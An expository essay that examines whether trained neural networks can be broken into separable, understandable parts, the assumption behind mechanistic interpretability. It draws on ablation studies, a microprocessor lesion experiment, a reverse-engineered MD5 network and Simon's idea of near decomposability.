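# Why mechanistic interpretability assumes that a neural network's computation can be broken into parts

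## What the assumption says

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. They look inside the network for smaller computations, work out what each one does, and check whether together they produce the behaviour the researchers want to explain. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the informal outline of a program. This approach assumes that a trained network contains smaller computations to find. It may, but the way engineers build and train networks does not guarantee it.

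### Networks and ablation

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple steps. Its input is a list of numbers encoding, say, an image or a piece of text, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers the network computes along the way, change from input to input. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect, but nobody chooses the procedure that the trained weights carry out.

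Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and starts with a list of numbers for each token. From there on, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every layer reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its own output back in. Two sorts of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately and contains the ordinary neurons of the previous paragraph. At any one position, then,

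final residual stream = token's starting numbers + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers,

and a last step converts that sum into a score for every possible next token. The formula looks like a ready-made decomposition. But each term depends on what the earlier layers have already added to the stream, so a sum of separate terms need not be a sum of separate jobs.

To find out what a component does, researchers usually remove it, or "ablate" it, and see what changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be the component's neutral state. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over some set of inputs, and resample ablation substitutes its activation on a different input. Both keep the network closer to its normal range, but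 according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and leave in place whatever is constant.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inserting activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, those activations carry information about the country. The experiment does not show what makes the answer a city, because both prompts call for one.

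### Three claims

The assumption behind mechanistic interpretability is really three claims, and a network could satisfy some of them without the others.

1. **Existence.** The computation has parts beyond the trivial ones.
2. **Separability.** Researchers can understand each part largely on its own, without tracking what all the other parts are doing.
3. **Recomposition.** The descriptions of the parts, put back together in the way the parts connect, account for the behaviour of the whole.

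Every network has two trivial decompositions, which take no work to find and explain nothing about how it computes. One treats the whole network as a single part, and the other lists each multiplication and addition. For the existence claim to hold, there must be another decomposition whose parts are larger than single arithmetic steps and simpler to describe than the entire network.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, nearly state the three claims in one phrase when they ask for "individually describable parts whose composition equals the whole". They note that a description can be true but useless, such as calling a component "a mathematical function". They therefore require a description to contain enough detail to rebuild the component. If *f* is the component and *f̂* is its reconstruction from the description alone, the distance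 *d*(*f*, *f̂*) must not exceed a chosen tolerance *ε*. With *ε* = 0, recomposition follows, since exact copies of all the parts, wired up the same way, compute the same function. But real descriptions are approximate, and small errors in hundreds of parts can build up on the way to the output, so recomposition needs a separate check.

Separability is a matter of degree. Suppose one part of a network computes *g* from half of the input and another computes *h* from the other half. If the network outputs *g* + *h*, removing *g* has the same effect whatever the value of *h*. If it outputs *g* × *h*, the effect of removing *g* depends on *h*, and when *h* is zero, removing *g* changes nothing. The network has two parts in both cases, and an observer can still describe what *g* computes, but in the product case the observer cannot state *g*'s contribution to the output without mentioning *h*.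 One such dependence is easy to write down, but if there were thousands and they interacted, it would make little sense to call *g* a part.

People sometimes confuse these three claims with others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. This is an additional assumption, because a network might have clean, separable parts whose jobs correspond to no human concept. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists among the field's key assumptions the idea that a sparse subset of the network carries out the algorithm. This also goes beyond the three claims, since a network could have separable parts and need nearly all of them.

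### Where the assumption enters the work

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of an engine, a piece of software or a neural network into three steps. The first, decomposition, is breaking the object into simpler parts. The second, description, is proposing what each part does and how the parts interact. The third, validation, is testing those proposals, for instance by predicting the effect of ablating a component, or by replacing it with a handmade version and checking that the network still works. The steps match the three claims fairly well. Decomposition requires existence, describing the parts one at a time requires separability, and the more demanding forms of validation test recomposition.

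When a test fails, the review recommends improving either the decomposition or the hypotheses about what the parts do. This is sensible, but the procedure includes no step for concluding that the network has no suitable parts. A researcher can always blame a failure on a poor choice of parts and try another. Gauderis and colleagues add that a poor decomposition can undermine the later steps without anyone noticing, since each description may be correct locally while the descriptions together explain nothing about the network's overall behaviour. Evidence about the assumption therefore has to come from the pattern of results across many attempts and from experiments designed to test it.

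The present form of the programme goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company OpenAI. After thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, the group proposed that the basic units of study should be features. These are properties of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and each would correspond to a neuron or to a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Features and the weights that connect them would form larger units, called circuits. For example, one neuron in the middle of the network responds to cars, and its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The group also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but this mattered less to the programme, and they wrote that it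 would not be fatal if this proposal failed.

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and meant them partly as advice about how to study networks. They also wanted the claims to be falsifiable, in that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. For one family of curve-detecting neurons, they set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it closely mimicked the original. On recomposition, they offered only the hope that "with sufficient effort" researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits.

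The essay also reported a problem with separability. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things; one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that no one can consider individually. Olah and colleagues took this as a reason to look for better parts than neurons. Researchers have responded this way throughout the field's history. They may well be right, but they would also look for better parts if the assumption were false and nobody had noticed yet.

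When Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers a year later, they wrote that mechanistic interpretability "requires us to break models down into human-interpretable pieces". Later authors have been more explicit that this requirement rests on an assumption. In the position paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues list four "core and often implicit assumptions" of interpretability research, including compositionality, the idea that complex computations arise from combinations of simpler, modular ones. They want a mathematical theory of learning to establish when such assumptions hold. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a way to split a network's weights into individual mechanisms, but adds the proviso "if such mechanisms exist".

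Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), who also split up a network's weights, acknowledge the assumption most plainly in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same extent. Otherwise, they argue, the network would not be modular, and no one could decompose it into separable functional units. They concede in a footnote that readers must first accept that such mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models.

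A network might fail this condition, because it uses all its components on every input, and still satisfy the three claims. A petrol engine uses its pistons, valves and crankshaft on every cycle, and it still has parts. A network that ran every input through the same five stages could be just as decomposable. Variation across inputs provides a way to detect parts by ablation, because removing a component should change nothing on inputs where it is idle. Methods that depend on idle components would struggle to find the parts of a network that has none.

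### What would count against each claim

The claim that such parts exist is the hardest of the three to refute, because a failed search shows only that one method found nothing. The evidence against it would be stronger if a range of good methods all produced decompositions of a trained network that were no simpler or more useful than arbitrary cuts. Whether such parts exist may also differ between networks. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) treats decomposability as a property that a given classifier may or may not have. The parts must preserve the classifier's behaviour around its decision boundary, where its answer changes from one category to another, and they must differ from one another in structure. Experiments on image and language networks showed systematic differences across domains.

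Separability would fail if the effect of each component depended heavily on the state of many others. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this dependence in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The score *Y* was the margin by which the model preferred that name to the wrong one. Each prompt had a counterfactual partner in which no name occurs twice. There are two natural ways to measure what a head contributes. One can run the original prompt, swap in the head's activation from the counterfactual, and see how far the score falls. Or one can run the counterfactual, restore the head's original activation, and see how far the score rises. The gap between the two results is the interaction:

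interaction = [*Y*(original) − *Y*(original, head swapped)] − [*Y*(counterfactual, head restored) − *Y*(counterfactual)].

If a head made the same contribution whatever the rest of the network was doing, the interaction would be zero. For one head that copies the right name to the output, the first measure gave 0.29 and the second gave 2.58. The two measures can also give different rankings of which heads matter. On the same task in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.15. On a grammar task whose paired prompts differ by a single word, it was 0.996, so a component can look separable or entangled depending on which inputs a researcher compares.

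Interactions of this size cast doubt on separability but do not refute it by themselves. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that heads with the same role tended to show similar patterns of interaction, which suggests that researchers could describe the dependences along with the parts. The number of dependences matters, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, a manageable list, but more than 10⁴³ possible groups. Separability still holds in a weakened form if individual effects and a modest number of interactions predict the effects of ablating larger groups, but part-by-part study will not work for that choice of parts if large new interactions keep appearing in groups of every size.

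The same experiments show how recomposition can go wrong. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads for the name task. Ablating those 26 lowered the score by about 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Adding these predicts a drop of about 6.2 from ablating all 144, but the actual drop was 3.68, smaller than the drop from ablating the circuit alone. The 118 heads help the model while the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone. An account of the parts could still recompose the whole, but only if it included this interaction as well as their separate contributions.

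More generally, the evidence against recomposition would be a gap between what the descriptions predict and what the network does that stays large however many parts researchers describe. A gap that shrinks steadily as they describe more parts would suggest that the work is unfinished. Even if the predicted outputs match the network's, that is too weak a test, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network agree on outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values also match the network's activations layer by layer.

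## Why a list of layers and weights is not yet an explanation

Anyone who has a copy of a trained network already has a complete and exact decomposition of it. The network applies one layer after another, so a network of three layers computes *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))), and each layer is a sum over its neurons. If a neuron in an MLP layer has incoming weights *w* and outgoing weights *v*, then, leaving aside the constants that most networks also add,

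layer output = *v*₁ ReLU(*w*₁ · *x*) + *v*₂ ReLU(*w*₂ · *x*) + …,

with one term for each neuron. ReLU is the usual name for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

A list of a network's layers and weights is accurate, and a computer needs nothing more to run the network. But the same kind of list exists for every network with that architecture, including one with random weights that can do nothing useful. So the list is not evidence that training has produced interesting parts, and it doesn't show which steps the network takes to solve its task.

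Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines well enough to teach them, and after training they also have every weight and can compute any activation. Yet nobody, Lillicrap and Kording wrote, could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

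The layers do not correspond to the steps of the computation either. Gauderis and colleagues note that an engineer can often flatten a computation that takes several layers into fewer, or spread it over more, so depth is a choice of implementation. One step in solving the task might take half a layer or three layers. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that the weights form one long vector with no obvious division into parts.

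### Two jobs in one small network

A very small network shows how a real separation can be invisible in the list. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and computes two hidden values:

*h*₁ = 0.6*a* − 0.8*b*
*h*₂ = 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*

From these it computes two outputs:

first output = ReLU(0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂)
second output = ReLU(−0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂)

The network performs two unrelated computations, but this is hard to see from its wiring diagram. All eight weights are nonzero, so each input feeds both hidden values and each hidden value feeds both outputs, which makes every output look dependent on both inputs. When we substitute the hidden values into the first output, the input *a* has weight 0.36 through *h*₁ and 0.64 through *h*₂, which add up to 1. The input *b* has weight −0.48 through *h*₁ and +0.48 through *h*₂, which add up to 0. The first output is therefore ReLU(*a*), and the same arithmetic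 reduces the second to ReLU(*b*).

Suppose a researcher who does not know this tries to find the parts by ablation, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The hidden values are −1 and 2, and the outputs are 1 and 2. Setting *h*₁ to zero changes the outputs to 1.6 and 1.2, which spoils both jobs. Setting *h*₂ to zero also spoils both. The researcher might conclude that the two jobs depend on the same parts and that removing either job would damage the other.

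That conclusion would be wrong, because the researcher removed the wrong things. When *a* rises by 1, the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) changes by (0.6, 0.8), and when *b* rises by 1, it changes by (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the researcher can remove what lies along one without changing what lies along the other. To remove the direction (0.6, 0.8), the researcher first calculates how much of it the hidden values contain, which is −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1. Subtracting that amount of the direction from (−1, 2) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), and the outputs become 0 and 2, so one job is gone and the other is intact.

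| Change to the hidden values | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Set *h*₁ to zero | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Set *h*₂ to zero | 0 | 0.8 |
| Remove the direction (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |

The network's two jobs are separate regardless of how the researcher prefers to see them. Removing the direction used for one job disturbs only that job's output, while removing almost any other direction would disturb both. But no single neuron does either job, and the list of layers and weights does not show that there are two.

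Many different lists of weights can also perform the same two jobs. The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are the cosine and sine of an angle of about 53 degrees, and any other angle would give a network with exactly the same outputs. At an angle of zero, *h*₁ equals *a*, *h*₂ equals *b*, four of the eight weights are zero, and the diagram shows two separate paths. Rotating the hidden values by a few degrees brings back every connection without changing the outputs.

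Multiplying out the weights by hand is enough to recover the separation in this example, because no nonlinear function acts on the hidden values. In a real network, ReLUs between the layers switch paths on and off depending on the input, so two paths may cancel on one input and not on another. The weights still determine everything the network does, but multiplying them out no longer shows what its jobs are.

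### A microprocessor with known parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether more experiments could reveal parts that are not apparent from the wiring. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system whose parts they already knew, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among all 3,510 of its transistors, accurately enough for a simulation to run classic video games.

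Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A good method for finding parts should find some of these.

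Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as three behaviours of an animal. They then damaged the chip one transistor at a time, forcing each to stay permanently on, and checked whether the simulated machine still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. The damage stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors and made no difference for 1,565. It stopped exactly two games for 200 transistors and exactly one game for 186. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

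A researcher who found 186 units that are each necessary for only one behaviour might start talking about "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". A transistor does something simple, such as helping to add two digits, and isn't specific to any game. Only one of the games tested needs that operation before its first frame, so a different set of games would probably pick out different transistors. An ablation shows what depends on a component under the conditions of the test, but further argument is needed to establish what the component does.

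The other methods also found structure without explaining how the chip works. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as neurons in the visual system respond to light, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions of the chip identified some connections correctly, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator, a register for results, on the other registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Several of these patterns tracked signals that matter in the chip, including its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could confirm this only because they had 25 known signals to compare with, and even then they learned little about how the chip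 processes information.

They concluded that the methods fell well short of a satisfying understanding even with unlimited data, not that the chip is beyond understanding. They wrote that better experiments would have helped, especially if they could have controlled which instruction the processor was running while they damaged it. Better theory would have helped even more, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

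The study is a limited guide to neural networks because it covered only the start of three games, used classic methods, and examined a processor, which differs in many ways from a brain or a trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can also choose inputs that isolate one task, which is close to what Jonas and Kording wished for. Still, the methods failed to find the separable parts that designers had built into the chip. An apparently successful search can also mislead, as when the Donkey Kong transistors seemed to be specialised to one game.

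Jonas and Kording wanted scientists to check their methods on systems with known answers, and researchers now do this with neural networks. *InterpBench* (2024) supplies transformers that contain a known circuit but whose weights and activations resemble those of ordinary trained ones, so researchers can measure how accurately an automatic method recovers the circuit. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that knowing the answer may bias researchers, and that tidy test cases favour methods that find the simple mechanisms everyone expected. Lindsay would rather apply the methods to trained networks that nobody understands, derive a hypothesis about how they work, and test it with new experiments. The two kinds of test complement each other, because a planted circuit can expose an unreliable method, but a method that recovers the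 circuit may still miss unfamiliar kinds of mechanism.

### Weights as a compiled program

Engineers could describe the chip's design at a higher level than its transistors. In an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) suggests where to look for the corresponding level in a neural network. Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the contents of the machine's memory. Compiling turns source code into instructions for a machine, and the result usually lacks the names and comments that made the source readable.

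The comparison with software explains why the weights are worth studying. A network that takes thousands of numbers as input has too many possible inputs for anyone to check its behaviour on each one. People who reverse engineer software face the same problem, and they get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also finite, even when there are hundreds of billions of them.

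But an instruction such as *y* = *x* + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what *x* and *y* stand for. Someone who reverse engineers a program must first work out which stretches of memory form one variable, and then what each variable represents. Olah argues that a weight is similar, since it describes how one activation affects a later one, and nobody can interpret it without knowing what both represent. The main task is therefore to break the activations into pieces that a person can understand independently. In the two-job network, the variables are *a* and *b*, which lie along two slanted directions in the hidden values. The weight 0.6 from *h*₁ to the first output is hard to interpret because *h*₁ mixes both variables.

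Software is easier in this respect, because processors work on whole bytes and so programs tend to store one thing per byte. Olah thinks something similar often happens in networks, where a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes variables more likely to line up with neurons. The two-job network applies no such function to its hidden values, so nothing favours the neat version over the rotated ones. Even in networks that do apply one, many neurons are still polysemantic, which Olah regards as a serious obstacle.

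Olah considers variables more important than modularity in the everyday programming sense of dividing a program into many small functions. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far worse. A compiled program has variables to recover because a person wrote it with variables, but nobody wrote a network's trained weights. The comparison therefore describes what reverse engineers would need to find in a network and gives them a reason to look, but it cannot show that the variables are there.

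Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network*, a blog post from the trading firm, describes a case in which the weights really did encode a program that people had written. The firm released every weight of a hand-built network with about 2,500 linear layers and challenged the public to work out what it did. For almost every input, the output was 0. A university student named Alex started at the end and could read the last two layers directly. They compare 16 whole numbers with 16 stored ones, using the expression

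ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1),

which equals 1 when *v* = *x* and 0 for any other whole number *v*. Adding the 16 results and subtracting 15 gives 1 only if all of them match.

The rest of the network was much harder. Alex spent hours tracing connections without finding a legible circuit that explained the whole. By merging neurons that copied a value or duplicated one another, Alex cut the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without changing what it computed, but a program for solving large systems of equations still could not find an input that produced a 1. A plot of the layers' widths then showed the same pattern repeating 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that turns a text into a number from which the text is very hard to recover. Alex ran several common hash functions on the same inputs as the network, and one called MD5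 matched.

The neurons only started to make sense after that. Alex recorded the values that each MD5 variable takes as the algorithm runs, searched the network for the same values, and found which groups of neurons held which variables. The explanation also led Alex to a fault that the puzzle's designers had not known about. For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network's results departed from MD5 because a circuit in the first seven layers stored the length of the input incorrectly.

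Although the reduced network of 75,000 nodes was exact and more than 96 per cent smaller than the original, it explained very little. Recognising MD5 gave Alex the variables and the steps connecting them. Alex could then work out what the network should do and find where it went wrong. But Alex recognised MD5 because it was already well known. A trained network may not match any published algorithm, in which case researchers need another way to judge whether one proposed set of parts is better than another.

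### What a decomposition must add

Gauderis and colleagues offer a way to make that judgement by separating a model's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, which specifies what the parts are and how they connect. The semantics is what the boxes compute, individually and together. One function can have many diagrams. The two-job network, for example, can be drawn with two hidden neurons that each connect to everything, or with two separate paths, one for *a* and one for *b*. The outputs are the same either way, so we cannot choose between the diagrams by comparing outputs.

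An explanation has to account for both the network's overall function and the diagram of its parts. The function alone describes what the network does but not how, and someone who looks only at the diagram can label a box "edge detector" without checking that it detects edges. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require that the explanation of a part based on its place in the diagram agree with the explanation based on studying what it computes.

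To rank the explanations that remain, they use description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down. The idea comes from statistics, where the minimum description length principle recommends the model that makes the total length of the model and the data as short as possible, counting only what the model leaves unexplained in the data. Applied to a network, it becomes

length of the network = length of the explanation + length of the corrections.

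The first term on the right measures the complexity of the explanation. The second measures how much correction the explanation needs to match the network. "It classifies animals" is a very short explanation, but the corrections would have to contain nearly the whole network. A full printout of the weights needs no corrections, but it is as long as the network itself.

In statistics, one usually minimises the sum of complexity and error, because the data are noisy and nobody knows what process produced them. A network's weights are fully known, so Gauderis and colleagues can treat the two terms separately. They look for the least complex explanation that lets a reader rebuild each part, within a tolerance *ε*, from its description alone. The error depends on the inputs used to measure it. Researchers may use ordinary data or include activations that they have deliberately altered, which is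 more demanding because it tests whether a part would behave as described under ablation.

Gauderis and colleagues use the example of a small linear model that turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. In the version with entangled parts, a shared box takes 32 of the inputs and passes four numbers to both an animal box and a colour box. In the version with separate parts, the colour box doesn't receive those four numbers and uses only the other 32 inputs.

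| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Entangled parts | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Separate parts | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

The comparison assumes that all three versions compute the same function, so the shared box must have contributed nothing to the colour scores. Under that assumption, the version that keeps animals and colours separate is also the shortest, because it leaves out connections that had no effect.

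Treating the network as "one big part" fails by the same accounting. The diagram is as simple as possible, but its single box contains all the complexity. A reader must be able to rebuild that box from its explanation, so the explanation has to cover everything the network does at once. The network is no easier to understand, because the reader has no smaller piece to start with.

Making every weight a part fails for the opposite reason. Each part is now trivial to explain ("multiply by 0.6") and a reader can rebuild it perfectly, which fully meets the demand for recoverable parts. But the complexity is now in the connections between the parts. At the rates in the example, giving each of the 200 weights its own box would take 3,200 bits for the boxes, plus 1,600 for the weights and more for the wires. Explaining each weight separately also leaves out how the weights work together. In the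 two-job network, the first output does not depend on *b* because −0.48 and +0.48 cancel. This fact involves four weights, so no explanation of a single weight contains it, and a person who had memorised all eight explanations would still have to work it out.

A list of neurons lies between these extremes, and it can fail in both ways at once. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes a neuron-by-neuron account of a network as perfectly accurate but needlessly long, with parts that each do several things. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that use a dictionary of recurring patterns to describe activations. A dictionary that grows without limit ends up as a list of cases, with one entry for every input.

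Description length also has weaknesses. The result depends on how many bits are assigned to each box or wire, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are naive. They say that the exact figures matter less than which version is shorter, but changing the figures can change that too. If each box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16, the single box would be the shortest of the three versions. In a network with billions of weights, the choice of figure would hardly affect a decomposition into a few dozen boxes, but it would greatly affect one into millions of small parts.

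A short description may also be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore account separately for how difficult it is to relate the parts to concepts people have. They count a new decomposition as an improvement only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it increases this difficulty. Nobody has a good way to measure the difficulty, which varies from one reader to another. In practice, researchers mostly minimise the length and hope that the parts will be understandable.

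### Whether a short description exists

All of this assumes that a shorter description exists. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one does for networks that do complicated things. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. A network that recognises objects has to store many particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. These facts come from the world, and no reformulation can remove them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader. They recommended studying how networks learn instead, because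 the learning rules are short enough to fit on a page.

Lindsay is more optimistic and thinks it is reasonable to expect a description of a network that is more compact than a list of all its weights and activity values. Alex's 75,000 nodes would have met this modest expectation. Lindsay also accepts that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, and thinks neuroscientists should take note if extensive work fails to find one.

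Something can be hard to compress and still have parts, which weakens the argument from incompressible facts. A telephone directory is one example, since a reader can understand each entry without the others. Similarly, a full description of a network that stored a million separate facts could be very long but easy to read one piece at a time. A network would be hard to explain if its facts and procedures were so mixed together that no piece made sense alone.

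Lillicrap and Kording's point about Go is harder to answer. They suggest that the rules for playing Go well have a long tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them still lacks much of what it takes to play well. If a network's parts are like that, researchers could describe hundreds of them correctly and still predict its behaviour poorly.

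## What it means for a system to have separable parts

How much a researcher can learn from a few parts of a system depends on how strongly those parts interact with the rest. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon developed this idea in terms that apply to molecules, business firms and economies.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's main example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Each cubicle starts at its own temperature. Simon describes the building with a matrix, a square table of numbers, where each entry is the rate of heat flow between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The entry is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do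 not touch.

Here is such a matrix for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The numbers are invented. They show how many degrees per hour a cubicle warms or cools for each degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large entries form two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Simon calls a matrix nearly decomposable if every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number *ε*. If those entries were all zero, the rooms would be two unconnected systems.

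Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the two in room B at 16 and 10. Five hours later, both cubicles in room A are at 24.4 degrees and both in room B are at 13.6. Ten days later, all four are at 19. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. Someone who knew nothing about room B would predict 25 degrees for room A after five hours and be wrong by only 0.6. In the long run, the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures. Swapping the starting temperatures of B1 and B2 would make no noticeable difference to room A. After the first few hours, one thermometer in each room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

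A network that passes each input through its layers once has no short run or long run of this kind, but near decomposability still makes it simpler to describe. A researcher who studies one part of a nearly decomposable network can replace the internal details of every other part with a short summary of its output.

The blocks can be hard to see. If we list the same cubicles in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, the large entries scatter across the matrix, although the building has not changed. Restoring the original order makes the rooms visible again. In the two-job network of the previous section, no reordering would help, and the blocks appear only when we replace the two hidden values with two slanted directions. Location doesn't reveal the parts of every system either. Simon observes that people find the parts of a cell by looking at where things are, but find social groups by looking at who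 interacts with whom, and that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. A neuron's position within an MLP layer has no meaning, so researchers have to look for parts in the interactions.

Simon loosened the definition to allow for one subsystem with strong links to most of the others. He did this because most industries in an economy interact strongly with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them. The residual stream has a similar role in a transformer, since every layer reads from it and writes to it.

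Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems but common in nature, partly because complex things evolve faster when they have stable parts. He acknowledged that these systems may also seem more common than they are, because people might be unable to understand, or even notice, complex systems without this structure. The same bias could affect mechanistic interpretability, because researchers mostly publish the circuits they managed to understand.

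### Dividing by structure and dividing by function

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) examined how biologists look for parts in practice, using historical cases from cell biology, genetics and cognitive neuroscience. They describe two strategies, decomposition and localization. Decomposition means distinguishing a system's components, and localization means attributing particular functions to particular structures.

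A structural decomposition divides a system by the physical properties of its pieces, such as their shape or location, while a functional one divides it by what the pieces contribute. For the microprocessor in the previous section, a list of transistors is structural, and a list of operations such as fetching an instruction, decoding it and adding two numbers is functional. Localization connects the two lists, for example by identifying the transistors that do the adding. In a transformer, the architecture supplies a structural decomposition into attention heads and MLP layers, but researchers have to propose the functional one.

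Both lists can be correct even when localization fails. The two-job network has two neurons and two functions, but neither neuron performs either function. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this is common and affects parameters and attention heads as well as neurons.

Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition and localization as heuristics, strategies that are often useful but can fail. Both rest on the assumption that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchical, which is sometimes false. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on how biochemists work, takes up Bechtel and Richardson's suggestion that the chains of chemical reactions in cells lack the modular structure that biochemists assume when they study each reaction in isolation. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory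 strategies in the biological sciences* that neuroscience already has good explanations that involve neither decomposing the system nor localizing its functions. If they are right, a neural network without separable parts could still be explained, though not with the kind of explanation that mechanistic interpretability researchers look for.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Marcin Rabiza (2026) applies the two strategies to neural networks, along with a further step, recomposition, in which scientists build a working model from what they have learned about the parts. His main example is the handmade copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors, mentioned in the first section. Before building it, the researchers sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families by what they respond to, and traced the weights to see how edge and line detectors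 feed the curve detectors. Rabiza takes the copy's success as evidence that this decomposition was accurate.

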